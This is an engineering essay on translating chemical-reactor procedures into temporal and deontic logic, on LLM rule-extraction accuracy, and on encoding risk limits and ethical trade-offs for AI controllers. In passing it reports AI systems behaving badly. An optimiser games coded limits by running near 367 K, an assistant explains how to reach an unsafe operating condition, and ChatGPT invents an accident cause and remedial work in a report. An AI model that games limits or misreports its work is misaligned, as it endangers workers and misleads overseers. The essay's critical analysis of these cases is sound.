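Suppose the reactor's operating procedure contains the sentence "If temperature exceeds 360 K, cooling must reach 80% or feed must stop within 5 minutes." An experienced operator would know what to do, but an engineer has to resolve several ambiguities to code the rule. "Cooling" could mean the valve position or the water flow. The five-minute limit might apply only to the feed or also to the cooling. Stopping the feed might be an equal alternative to cooling, or a last resort if cooling fails.

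The engineer takes these questions to whoever owns the procedure and writes down the answers. Suppose they agree the rule means that whenever the reactor is above 360 K, within the next 300 seconds either the measured cooling-water flow must be at least 80% of its design value or the feed must have stopped. The hazard study must also show that five minutes is short enough. The alarm is only 8 K below the operating limit, so the reactor must heat by less than 1.6 K a minute to stay below the limit for that long. At 2 K a minute, it would reach the 370 K trip at the end of the five minutes.

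Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time. In STL the rule becomes

G[0,H] ( T > 360 → F[0,300] ( c ≥ 80 ∨ f ≤ 1 ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G[0,H] | "Always": the statement in brackets must hold at every moment from now until time H, when the check ends |
| T > 360 | The reactor temperature is above 360 K |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
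| F[0,300] | "Eventually": the statement in brackets must be true at some moment in the next 300 seconds |
| c ≥ 80 | The cooling-water flow is at least 80% of its design value |
| ∨ | Or (one is enough) |
| f ≤ 1 | The feed is at most 1% of normal, because flow meters seldom read exactly zero |

*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines signal temporal logic using threshold comparisons, "not", "and", and a timed "until". The formula φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ is true at some time between a and b from now, and that φ holds at every moment before that. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ".

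If the temperature passes 360 K at noon and the cooling flow rises from 55% to 82% by 12:04, the recorded upset satisfies the formula at noon. If the flow reaches that level only at 12:06 and the feed has kept running, the plant has broken the rule, but a program monitoring live data cannot confirm this before 12:05. To prevent a breach, a checker has to apply the same formula to a predicted trend.

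The formula also reproduces the engineer's mistakes exactly. As written, a cooling flow that touches 80% for one second every five minutes satisfies it, even if the reactor goes on heating. Whoever wrote the procedure surely meant the cooling to stay up. A better version replaces the part after the arrow with

F[0,300] G[0,600] ( c ≥ 80 ∨ f ≤ 1 )

so that a ten-minute spell must begin within five minutes, and at every moment of that spell the cooling is sufficient or the feed is off.

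The word "exceeds" can cause a similar mistake. Ye and colleagues distinguish being above a threshold from crossing it, and they code a phrase like "rises above" as a crossing only where the requirement explicitly describes a change. If the engineer had coded 360 K as a crossing in the original formula, briefly reaching 80% once after the alarm would have satisfied the rule until the temperature fell below 360 K and rose above it again.

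Rules about step order use the same operators without the measurements. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) restricts every rule it extracts to one of two templates:

¬((¬P₁) U P₂)

□(P₁ → ◇P₂)

The upper template forbids a sensitive action P₂ until a check P₁ has held. The lower template requires that a trigger P₁ lead to a response P₂ (□ and ◇ mean "always" and "eventually", without time limits). Fixed templates leave a language model fewer ways to go wrong, and these two may suit office software, but they are too loose for a plant. The lower one would accept a response three days after the trigger. In the upper one, a check never expires, so if an operator confirmed the cooling flow at 06:00, an action that depends on it would still be allowed at 18:00. Plant rules need a time limit on both the response and the validity of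 the check.

### Measuring the distance to a limit

STL can return a margin as well as a yes or no. The operating limit is a separate rule, G(368 − T ≥ 0), and for each reading the margin is 368 K minus the temperature. "Always" is only as good as its worst moment, so the program takes the smallest value. For readings of 355, 361 and 366 K, that gives

min(368 − 355, 368 − 361, 368 − 366) = min(13, 7, 2) = 2 K

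A negative result would show how far the reactor had gone over the limit. The program takes the largest value for "eventually" and "or", because it is enough for a condition to hold at one moment or for one of several conditions to hold. Conditions on different quantities need a common scale to be comparable, because one percentage point of cooling flow doesn't remove the same amount of heat that one percentage point of feed adds.

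A margin of 2 K leaves little room for a further temperature rise or a measurement error. The temperature rose 5 K between the last two readings, and another rise of that size would take the reactor to 371 K, past both the limit and the trip. If the thermometer reads 2 K low, the true margin is already zero. An engineer can allow for that error by coding the limit as 366 K.

### Linking, testing and signing off the rule

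The letters T, c and f have no meaning in the control system until the engineer links them to tags, the short codes that identify each instrument and valve. Cooling alone may have three plausible tags: the command to the valve, the valve's measured position and the water flow. If the pump fails, the valve is fully open but hardly any water passes through it, and a rule linked to the valve position would still be satisfied. Translation software also has difficulty with this step. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) reports that existing systems handled the logic of a sentence accurately but had difficulty linking it to the objects and states of a particular setting.

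Time limits need the same care, because the version of STL that Ye and colleagues use measures intervals in readings instead of units of time. If the plant's data arrive once a minute, F[0,300] gives a condition five hours to become true.

The engineer then runs the rule on upsets with known answers. In each of these the reactor stays at 361 K, and unless the row says otherwise, the feed is running and the cooling flow is below 80%:

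| Test upset | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Cooling flow reaches 85% after 3 minutes and stays there | Pass |
| Cooling flow stays at 79% | Fail |
| Feed stops for good after 4 min 59 s | Pass |
| Feed stops for good after 5 min 1 s | Fail |
| Cooling valve fully open, water flow 30% | Fail |
| Cooling-flow signal lost | No verdict, and an alert to the operator |

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), on rules drawn from legislation, has experts write such tests for ordinary and unusual cases, and a rule must pass them before use. Automated tests are its main quality check, ahead of manual review. That seems too weak for a plant, because an engineer who misread "cooling" as valve position when writing the formula would repeat the mistake in the tests. Someone who runs the reactor should write the tests from the procedure, without having read the formula.

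After the tests, the owner of the procedure signs the interpretation, a control engineer signs the links to the tags, and the coded rule goes through management of change like any other alteration. Its record includes the revision of the procedure it came from. When revision 8 replaces revision 7, the coded rule should lapse until someone has compared the two texts. Equipment changes can also alter what a rule means, even when its wording stays the same. For example, a new pump with a different design flow changes what 80% means.

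### Permissions, exceptions and priorities

STL describes what the measurements must do. It has no symbol for what somebody is allowed to do. Deontic logic adds three: [O] for obligation, [P] for permission and [F] for prohibition (unrelated to the F of STL). Legal rules also have exceptions, so Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use a "defeasible" version, in which one rule can override another. Each rule has a label, some conditions and one conclusion. For the reactor's optimiser, a site might write:

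ban: optimiser ⇒ [F] changeFeed

upset: optimiser, abnormalSituation, flowConfirmed ⇒ [P] changeFeed

sensor: optimiser, thermometerSuspect ⇒ [F] changeFeed

priorities: upset > ban, sensor > upset

To reach a conclusion, the program needs a rule whose conditions are all true. It then checks that every rule with the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is overridden by a higher-priority rule. In an abnormal situation with a confirmed flow reading, the optimiser may change the feed because the permission outranks the general ban. If the thermometer becomes suspect, the permission no longer applies. If the engineer had forgotten to rank the permission above the ban, the program could reach neither conclusion, and a cautious checker should treat that as a refusal.

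Some of these gaps are easy to find before start-up. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) encodes extracted rules as logical constraints and uses a solver to search for circumstances in which the rules both require and forbid the same thing. An engineer can then review each conflict and may find a missing priority or a real contradiction between two procedures.

The same logic can express what is required after a failure. The site could require 80% cooling, and require stopping the feed only if the cooling has not recovered in time. Either response satisfies the STL formula, so an AI system could always satisfy it by stopping the feed at the first sign of trouble, which would lose considerable production.

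Permissions often depend on the state of the plant as well as the role. The simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz has three modes: normal, upset, and emergency after a plant trip. In the configurations that enforce permissions, an AI agent may not change setpoints in emergency mode. In the other modes, it may set the reactor temperature only between 325 and 340 K. Opening the valve that vents the reactor to relieve pressure requires evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan. The agent has no command for bypassing an interlock. This is safer than prohibiting the bypass, because misreading an exception cannot make the command available.

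Long chains of exceptions are a good reason not to let language models make the final decision. According to *Confidently Wrong*, models apply simple combinations of rules well but do poorly when exceptions run three levels deep. The optimiser's rules would reach three levels with one more line that restores the permission if a second thermometer agrees with the suspect one. A rule engine applies such a chain the same way every time, but this helps only if the rules in it are correct.

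### Plant profiles and knowledge graphs

A coded rule depends on facts about the plant, such as which spare belongs to each pump and what each trip shuts. A plant profile collects these facts in one versioned record. The profiles Misra and colleagues released consist of four files. The manifest describes the profile and links the other files. The system graph holds the operating states and the possible moves between them. The safety-case graph supports the checks on evidence, hazards, permitted actions and consequences. The last file contains procedures and test cases, including the conditions for calling someone more senior.

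The program that reads the profile is meant to stay the same for every plant. The evidence for this is limited so far, because the two released profiles, for a cooled reactor and a distillation column, come from the same project. Misra and colleagues propose the much larger Tennessee Eastman process as the next test, and say that having to change the common program for it would count against their claim.

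Many profiles store their facts as a knowledge graph, in which each item is a node and each link is a named relation, such as "pump B is the spare for pump A". Vyas and Mercangöz needed 680 nodes and 1,157 relations to describe one reactor, one column and their equipment. Their graph covers 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps and 11 interlocks with 37 override rules, and it links 16 kinds of fault to 20 symptoms.

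During an upset, their software starts from the active alarms, the three most likely faults and other signs of trouble, and follows the relations in the graph one step outwards. The language model receives only that part of the graph. For the invented reactor, a search starting from low cooling flow would retrieve the pump, the spare pump and the command that starts the spare. If the engineer left out the link between the pumps, the model might never receive the fact it needed.

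*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) separates the vocabulary from the plant data so that other sites can reuse the vocabulary, which draws on existing engineering standards for describing structure, functions and faults. The data still have to come from each site's piping drawings, interlock lists, operating limits, maintenance records and cause-and-effect matrices (tables showing which valves each trip moves).

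Collecting all this is expensive. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) calls the knowledge graph the dominant cost of deployment. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day, and they raise serious concerns about burnout. At that rate, 300 pages of procedures would take 60 to 75 working days before any testing. Plant procedures are more regular than statutes, so this estimate may be too high.

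The tutorial treats the work as something done once per plant. That looks optimistic, because every approved change to a limit, pump or procedure also requires an update to the profile. A simulated plant avoids much of this problem. Vyas and Mercangöz generate the drawings from the simulator's own definitions and automatically check the documented interlocks against the working logic. A real site has to build its graph from drawings that may be years out of date.

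Both groups want engineers to review the result. The tutorial says that automated extraction still needs human review wherever safety depends on the document. Misra and colleagues warn that a profile with incomplete procedures or wrong limits will produce misleading verdicts, and they want every rule to include its source and rationale.

### How accurately language models extract rules

Using a language model to write the rules might reduce these costs. The published measurements of how well this works come from consumer law, company guidelines and engineering-style sentences, so they are indirect evidence for process safety.

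Horner and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on three sections of the Australian telecoms code on customer complaints, for which experts had written 52 reference rules. The best configuration, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code, produced 45 rules, 36 of which matched a reference rule in both conditions and conclusion. It missed the other 16 reference rules. The score slightly understates the model's accuracy, because a correct rule was counted as wrong if the experts had left it out or merged it with another.

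In those tests, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, but they put in too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones. They also failed to follow cross-references. When one clause depended on compliance with another, the model invented a name for that condition and never connected it to the other clause. This is a problem for plant procedures, which are full of phrases like "after completing section 6". The models' output also varied between runs with identical settings, so a site should extract a rule once, review it and freeze it.

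Human coders are also an unreliable standard for comparison. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A plant starts with an advantage because its tag list is already a common vocabulary.

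Ye and colleagues' test is closer to plant work. It pairs engineering requirements from six fields, including industrial systems, with the correct STL formulas, and 73% of the items need a calculation such as a unit conversion. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 26% on the English items under automatic scoring, but that scoring marked down correct formulas that were worded differently. When people judged 100 of the English answers for meaning, Claude Opus 4.7 and the group's own small, specially trained model each got 53% right, and DeepSeek-V4 got 50%. The general-purpose models invented operators, made conversion errors and picked the wrong signals. Newer models may do better, but scores would have to be much higher before a site could skip the review.

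Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in making LLM agents safe. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. The reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. However, outputs with valid syntax but the wrong meaning recur across the field, and they are dangerous because a syntax check will not catch them.

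Results look better when the target is less exact. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company guideline documents, with a hallucination rate of 3.2% and coverage of 82.6%. An automatic judge approved 71.4% of the rules and sent the rest, roughly 1,114, to people for review. At five minutes each, the review would take about 93 hours. It would not recover the rules that the system failed to extract, because those never enter the queue.

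A second pass can catch many errors. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a language model checks whether the original sentence supports each finished rule. This step found 94.6% of 650 errors planted by the researchers, including permissions turned into prohibitions, and missed about 35. Planted errors are probably more clear-cut than natural ones. One of the real errors turned a request to a person into an automatic action. In a control room, an error like that could make the system cut the feed instead of asking the operator to do it. *Executable Governance for AI* adds a simple test, which is to reword the source clause slightly, extract the rule again and check whether "must" has become "must not".

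These results support using a language model to write first drafts of the rules and look for discrepancies, but not using its rules in a plant before a person has read them.

### What a wrong rule does in the plant

Suppose an extraction tool links the cooling condition to the valve position, and the pump fails. The valve opens fully, the checker reports that cooling has reached 80%, and the reactor keeps heating. The trip at 370 K still works, because it shares nothing with the checker. But the site sized that trip on the assumption that operators would deal with nine upsets out of ten. If the reassuring report stops them from acting at all, the rupture frequency becomes

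0.2 × 1 × 0.01 × 1/200 = 0.00001 a year

or ten times what the company tolerates. That is the worst case, since some operators would distrust the report and look at the flow meter.

People notice an error sooner when it makes a rule too strict than when it makes the rule too lenient. If a five-minute deadline is coded as five seconds, it will raise false alarms in the first week, and someone will fix it. If it is coded as five hours or left out altogether, it will raise no false alarms. A low rate of complaints about the checker is therefore poor evidence that its rules are right. Reviewers should check each sentence of the written procedure against the code, because reading only the coded rules will never reveal an omission.

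### When the coded rule holds and the law is broken

Even a perfect translation captures only what somebody wrote down. Operators who learn that the reactor must not exceed 368 K normally keep it well below that, out of habit and because a constant alarm is unpleasant. An optimiser scored on yield may settle at 367 K with the cooling at 80%. This would satisfy both coded rules, but the alarm would sound continuously and operators would lose the minutes of warning it was meant to give them. Engineers can prevent this by also coding the approved operating range (say, 345 to 355 K), but they have to notice that they had been relying on the operators' habit.

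The facts behind a rule can also change. If the site starts buying a more concentrated feed, the reactor releases more heat at the same temperature, and 368 K may no longer be safe. The AI system would still keep to that limit. The company would be in breach if it had made the change without review or left the old limit in its safety information.

European law widens the gap between the written rule and the coded check, because no finite list of conditions can satisfy a duty to take all necessary measures. Horner and colleagues note that only the courts can give a law its authentic interpretation, and only for disputed provisions. Until a court does so, the coded version is the company's own reading. A log showing that the AI system passed every check is good evidence of how the software behaved, but an inspector can still ask why the company chose 368 K.

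## Putting ethical judgements into the decision rule

The choice of 368 K depends partly on chemistry and partly on a judgement about how much danger is acceptable in return for more production. Companies made such judgements long before they had AI, usually without calling them ethical.

### Values that plants already encode

Many hazard-study teams rank accidents with a consequence matrix, a table that grades harm to workers, the public, the environment and the company's finances on one scale of severity. In the typical matrix shown in *AI and Process Safety Ethics*, from the process safety newsletter PSM Report, the "very severe" row covers a worker's death, several serious injuries, or a financial loss of $10 million or more. PSM Report concludes that the matrix values a life at $10 million.

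That conclusion is more exact than the matrix allows. The row has no upper limit, so it also includes a $50 million fire and an accident with three deaths. By grouping these events, the company still makes a value judgement, often an inherited one, that they deserve the same effort at prevention. PSM Report traces such figures to government cost-benefit analysis, matrices copied from other companies, past legal settlements and pragmatism, since a much higher figure would seem to require closing the plant.

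Regulators have also published limits on the risk of death. The British ones come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*:

| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public on whom others impose the risk | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of any individual, worker or public | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
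| One accident at a major site that kills 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

HSE describes these as guidelines to apply with common sense. They are also poor targets because most industries do far better. In 1999/2000, about one worker in 14,600 died in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas. An optimiser set to keep the risk just below 1 in 1,000 could make a plant more than 14 times as dangerous as that industry and still meet the guideline.

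HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* sets separate tests for people and the environment. Companies should reduce risks to people as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP) and use the best available technology against risks to the environment. A program that puts a monetary value on a polluted river and adds it to the other costs therefore doesn't follow the structure of the British rules.

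### Does AI force these values into the open?

PSM Report argues that using AI to balance safety against production requires someone to state ethical judgements that the company had left unsaid. When people made the final decision, a facilitator could override the risk matrix if its answer seemed wrong, and a manager could escalate a case on moral grounds. An AI system needs explicit weights, thresholds and constraints, which a principle such as "safety is priceless" does not provide.

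A controller trained by reinforcement learning can't learn without a numerical score, but the trade-offs in that score may not be obvious. If a developer awards one point per pound of profit and deducts 1,000 points for a trip, they have priced a trip at £1,000, perhaps without noticing.

The argument is much weaker for language models. An assistant can recommend continuing to run at 365 K without having been given any prices. Its trade-off then comes from its training and the wording of the question, so the site has no number to inspect. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (Tan and Hoffmann, 2026) describes an operator who asks an assistant how to reach an unsafe operating condition that looks more profitable. The assistant might answer from its general knowledge of similar processes, although the site's procedures contain no such instructions. A company that uses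 a language model has to make a deliberate decision to write down its values, because the software will run without them.

Writing a value down also leaves open who had the right to choose it. HSE based its criterion for 50 deaths on a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. An engineer who tunes a reward function has no comparable mandate from the people who live near the plant.

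In practice, companies set their own criteria. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) say in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies often justify these criteria poorly and sometimes set them wrongly. They are consultants who sell this kind of analysis, but they also cite HSE's finding that the justification is generally poor.

Neilson and Nicholls's *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, an undated slide deck by an HSE official and a consultant, adds that many people treat *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* as guidance for industry, when it is a discussion document on how HSE regulates. Industry and the regulator have been drafting a joint guideline since 2021, and Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* says it is expected later in 2026. The guideline should make the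 calculations more consistent. The announced contents cover how to find, analyse and assess accident scenarios and how to demonstrate ALARP, but leave open how much say the neighbours should have.

### ALARP and the value of a prevented death

The ALARP test comes from a 1949 case about a mine roadway, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. As a formula, the company must adopt the measure unless

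cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm prevented > disproportion factor

In the following illustration every figure is invented except the value of a death. A new cooling supply would cut the frequency of a reactor rupture from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. A rupture would kill five people, and the plant has 20 years left to run. The expected number of deaths prevented is

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × 5 × 20 = 0.009

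HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the cost to society of a fatal injury as £2,264,000 for 2024/25, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 is financial, including lost output. The benefit of the new cooling supply is therefore

0.009 × £2,264,000 = £20,376

With a disproportion factor of 10, the company should be ready to spend up to £203,760.

The £2,264,000 figure is the value of small reductions in risk spread over many people, not a price at which a company may knowingly let someone die. HSE estimates that a death costs the employer £111,200, so an optimiser that learned the cost of accidents from the company's own accounts would undervalue a death about twentyfold.

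There is no official formula for the disproportion factor. HSE says companies must justify the factor they use in light of all the circumstances, and that it should rise with the risk. One HSE rule of thumb is a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE says its major-hazards inspectors use similar figures. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE circular that has since been withdrawn, suggested a factor of at least 10 at the edge of the intolerable region and at least 1, possibly 2, where the risk is almost broadly acceptable.

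The choice of factor can determine whether the company has to buy the cooling supply. If the supply costs £100,000, the company can refuse with a factor of 3, which requires it to spend at most £61,128, but must buy it with a factor of 10. The estimated frequency matters as much, since HSE warns in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If both rupture frequencies were three times as high, a factor of 3 would justify spending up to £183,384.

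HSE also restricts how a company may use this calculation. A cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk, and it can't make an ALARP case on its own. A company can't use one to avoid relevant good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. The analysis must ignore the company's ability to pay. If a safety measure also saves money, for instance by preventing damage to the reactor, the company must subtract the saving from the measure's cost.

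ALARP is therefore a poor calculation to give an AI controller during an upset. It is a test of which protective measures a plant should have, and people have to argue over the disproportion factor. It is also used to find improvements on the present level of safety. An optimiser that proposes a hotter reactor because the extra yield is worth more than the extra expected deaths is using the same numbers to justify more risk. HSE lets companies relax a control when circumstances change, but only if the risks remain as low as is reasonably practicable.

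### Where a weighted sum fails

The simplest way to put several values into a controller is to give each a weight and add them up. With one product and one possible accident, the score for an hour of running is

score = production gain − (chance of the accident × deaths × value of a death)

Suppose the reactor's cooling has weakened and a controller must choose the feed for the next hour. As before, a rupture would kill five people. Shutting down also carries some risk, both in stopping the plant and in restarting it later. The gains and probabilities are invented.

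| Choice | Production gain | Chance of rupture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feed | £5,000 | 10 in 10 million | £4,989 |
| Feed at 80% | £4,000 | 1 in 10 million | £3,999 |
| Feed at 70% | £3,500 | 0.9 in 10 million | £3,499 |
| Shut down | £0 | 2 in 10 million | −£2 |

At full feed the expected loss of life costs only £11.32 an hour, so the controller runs on. It makes the same choice in every later hour, because each decision looks at one hour by itself. Over 8,000 operating hours, the accident frequency reaches

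8,000 × 0.000001 = 0.008 a year

or once in 125 years. A worker who is there a quarter of the time, and would die in any rupture that happened then, faces a risk of 0.002 a year, or 1 in 500. That is twice HSE's upper limit for workers, before counting any other hazard on the site.

The plant would also fail a test for accidents with several deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, extended the 50-death criterion to other accidents by making the allowed frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The limit for five deaths is therefore 1 in 500 a year, which the reactor would exceed by a factor of four.

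The engineer could make the controller prefer 80% feed to full feed by raising the value assigned to a death, but that value would have to exceed £222 million, nearly 100 times the official figure. If a rise in the product's price doubled all the gains, the necessary value would double too. The underlying problem, according to HSE, is that criteria based on costs and benefits put no upper bound on risk, so a large enough profit will outweigh any value the engineer chooses.

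Weighted sums are still useful for choosing among conditions that are all safe enough. For example, trading steam against yield at 350 K doesn't require an absolute rule.

### Hard constraints and strict priorities

A hard constraint rules out any option that violates it, whatever the benefits. If the site forbids a rupture risk above 1.5 in 10 million in any hour, the controller can't choose full feed, so it chooses 80% feed, the most productive option left.

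The same constraint also forbids shutting down, at 2 in 10 million. That does no harm while the controller can reduce the feed, but if the feed valve jams, the controller has no permitted option. Two constraints can also conflict directly. A site might forbid any release of the reactor's contents to the air and also forbid exceeding the vessel's pressure limit. If venting is the only way to lower the pressure, the controller has to break one of these rules. Engineers need to decide in advance which one to break, and to provide a fallback, such as the existing trip, that the AI can use without permission.

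A more basic objection is that every running plant carries some risk of death, so a literal rule against risking lives would close them all, and closing them also carries risk. A limit above zero avoids this problem, but it can accept an option with a risk of 1.4 in 10 million and reject one at 1.6, even though such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten. HSE adds that fixed limits can push regulators towards worst-case assumptions that bear little resemblance to reality.

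The best reply is to limit the risk that builds up over time as well as the risk of a single act. If pₜ is the chance of a rupture in hour t and B is the site's allowance for a year, the controller must keep

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … ≤ B

Suppose the site limits the total rupture risk from running with weak cooling to one in a million per year. One hour at full feed would use up this allowance, as would ten hours at 80% feed. The site could then run through a short upset but not operate that way routinely, a distinction the weighted sum missed. It should also keep an hourly cap, because a limit on only the total or average risk, which some reinforcement-learning methods use, would allow one very dangerous hour among many safe ones.

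A controller scored on production will tend to use up an allowance of this kind, even though ALARP requires the company to keep reducing risk below the limit. The probabilities are also almost impossible to check. To show with 95% confidence that the hourly risk is below one in a million, a plant would need about 3 million hours without a rupture, or 375 years of operation. Engineers would do better to turn the allowance into something measurable, such as a maximum of ten hours a year with the cooling flow below a stated value. A program can enforce that limit reliably, and people can still debate the doubtful probability in the hazard study.

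With a strict order of priorities, the controller compares the options on safety alone and considers production only if they tie. In the example, it would choose 70% feed because 0.9 is less than 1. The plant would give up £500 an hour to avoid a chance of one in 100 million, which amounts to £10 billion for each death prevented. The difference between the two risks is also far too small to measure.

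Treating small differences in risk as ties can make the controller's rankings circular. For example, suppose three temperatures have risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 in 10 million, hotter running earns more, and the program ignores any difference below 0.5. The middle temperature beats the coolest because they tie on safety and the middle one earns more. The hottest beats the middle for the same reason. But the coolest beats the hottest, because a difference of 0.8 is too large to ignore. Fixed bands ("below 1.5 counts as equal") prevent the circle but have the same sharp cutoff as constraints.

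HSE's framework combines the approaches. It sets a ceiling on risk that applies whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below the ceiling, costs are taken into account, with a deliberate bias towards safety. Good practice applies throughout. Neilson and Nicholls also have a site meet the risk limits before it weighs further measures by cost. For an AI controller, the equivalent is to remove options that break the limits, then use a weighted sum to choose among the rest. ADMITBench, the framework by Misra and colleagues, likewise doesn't let an action's strengths make up for a failed check.

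### Who carries the risk

A total of expected deaths leaves out who might die. Suppose the AI system can relieve the reactor's pressure either by asking two operators to open a valve by hand, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, or by venting gas towards 200 houses, with a 1 in 20 million chance of killing one resident in each. The expected deaths are 0.00002 for the valve and 0.00001 for the vent, so a program that minimises expected deaths chooses the vent. Limits on individual risk don't prevent this, because the added risk to each resident is tiny.

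There are decent arguments for treating the residents differently. HSE's limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) justifies cautious public criteria because the public's risk is involuntary. Some residents may also get no benefit from the reactor, whereas operators earn a wage from it. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), contrasts the risks people choose for themselves with major hazards, where many people may be affected and the benefits may go to one group. McDermid, in *Ethics and AI*, wants everyone exposed to a risk to receive some benefit from it.

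Workers' consent is a limited justification for exposing them to risk. A worker in a town with one large employer hasn't chosen the risk very freely, and people can agree only to risks they know about. An optimiser may change the risk every hour without notifying anyone. The company can't ask for consent every time a setpoint changes, but it can explain the approved operating range to workers and consult them before widening it.

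British guidance doesn't ban moving risk from one group to another. HSE gives the example of a fan that blows workshop fumes outside, and says the company should subtract the added risk to the public from the benefit to employees. The company should make that judgement when designing the plant. During an upset, an AI system shouldn't be allowed to transfer risk this way unless the site has already approved it in the emergency plan.

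There is less agreement on whether one accident that kills ten people is worse than ten accidents that kill one person each. The same HSE principles say that society is more averse to the single large accident, and that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect this. The withdrawn COMAH guidance recommended a plain count of expected deaths, because research had questioned using a mathematical aversion factor. HSE also says there are no agreed weights for comparing, for example, the death of a child with the death of an elderly person. A developer would therefore have to invent any age weights used in a controller.

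Some unfairness comes from simple accounting errors. Stanley and colleagues stress that individual risk is the sum of the risks from all the hazards one person faces. If a worker is exposed to 20 accident scenarios and the software allows each a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, every scenario can pass while the worker's total risk reaches 1 in 500 a year.

Adjusting for shifts can cause a similar mistake. Neilson and Nicholls report that some operating companies wanted to divide the highest individual risk by the number of shifts or teams, because each person is on site only part of the time. This is correct if the figure assumes someone is present all day. But the 1 in 500 in the weighted-sum example already allows for absence. Dividing it by four would count absence twice and give 1 in 2,000, which would wrongly appear to be well below HSE's limit.

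Averages can also hide the risk to the person in the most danger. If a flow reading seems unreliable, the assistant may sensibly recommend a check at the pump, but at 365 K that check would send someone towards a reactor close to its trip point. The site can code a rule that stops the assistant from recommending work near the reactor above a stated temperature, even though the diagnosis is less certain without the check.

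### Monitoring workers and professional duty

Tan and Hoffmann, who work for the automation company ABB, report that workers and works councils fear surveillance and replacement by machines. McDermid sees a real trade-off behind the second fear, since automation that takes people out of danger may also take away their livelihoods. Safety constraints in a controller cannot determine how many jobs a site should keep.

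An AI system needs a record that someone confirmed the cooling flow, and when. A manager could use the same record to rank operators by speed. Designers can limit this surveillance by having the software store a role instead of a name, delete records after a fixed period and keep them out of the personnel system. The company and its workforce also have to agree whether managers may ever use the records for discipline. This affects safety as well as privacy, because an operator who expects punishment for slowness may confirm readings without looking at them.

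Professional codes add duties for the engineers who build and approve these systems. AIChE's code of ethics requires members to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount and to warn their employers formally of dangers arising from their work. "Paramount" makes better sense as a duty on engineers to refuse to approve unsafe designs and to speak up when others overlook a danger than as a strict order of priorities. Applied literally to every setpoint, a strict order would lead to the same absurd result as the £10 billion choice above.

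A program can't take over that duty. McDermid, a software engineer and a non-executive director of HSE, asked ChatGPT to write a statutory accident report. The report included an invented cause for the accident and remedial work that nobody had done, neither of which was in his request. Newer systems than the one he used may invent less, but an engineer who signs such a report without checking it still fails in a professional duty. Legal liability also stays mainly with the company.

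McDermid recommends extending the safety case (the structured argument that a plant is safe enough) to cover ethical claims. The company would identify who benefits from the AI system and who bears its risks, and give evidence that people keep meaningful control and that the balance of benefits and risks is fair. This won't produce a formula for fairness, but it would expose cases like the 200 houses while there is still time to change the design.

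### What to code and what to leave to governance

| Judgement | What a program can enforce | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on individual risk | Maximum hours in each hazardous operating condition | The limit, and how much of it this plant may use |
| ALARP | That each approved safety measure is in service | Whether the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate |
| Workers and the public | Separate totals for each group, and no unapproved transfer | Which transfers are fair |
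| Environment | Limits on releases, kept apart from the production score | Which technology is the best available |
| Consent | That a consultation on this operating range is on record | Whether the workforce had a real say |
| Monitoring | Who can read the logs, and for how long | What managers may use them for |
| Professional duty | That a named engineer has approved the design | Whether that engineer was free to refuse |

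The numbers in the enforceable conditions belong in the plant profile, each with its reason, approver and review date. The AI system should be able to read them but not change them. A new weight also needs management of change, because it can change the reactor's temperature just as a new setpoint can. Replacing £2,264,000 with £111,200 in a reward function changes one line of code and no equipment, so a review limited to equipment changes would miss it.

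## Keeping a learning controller inside safe limits

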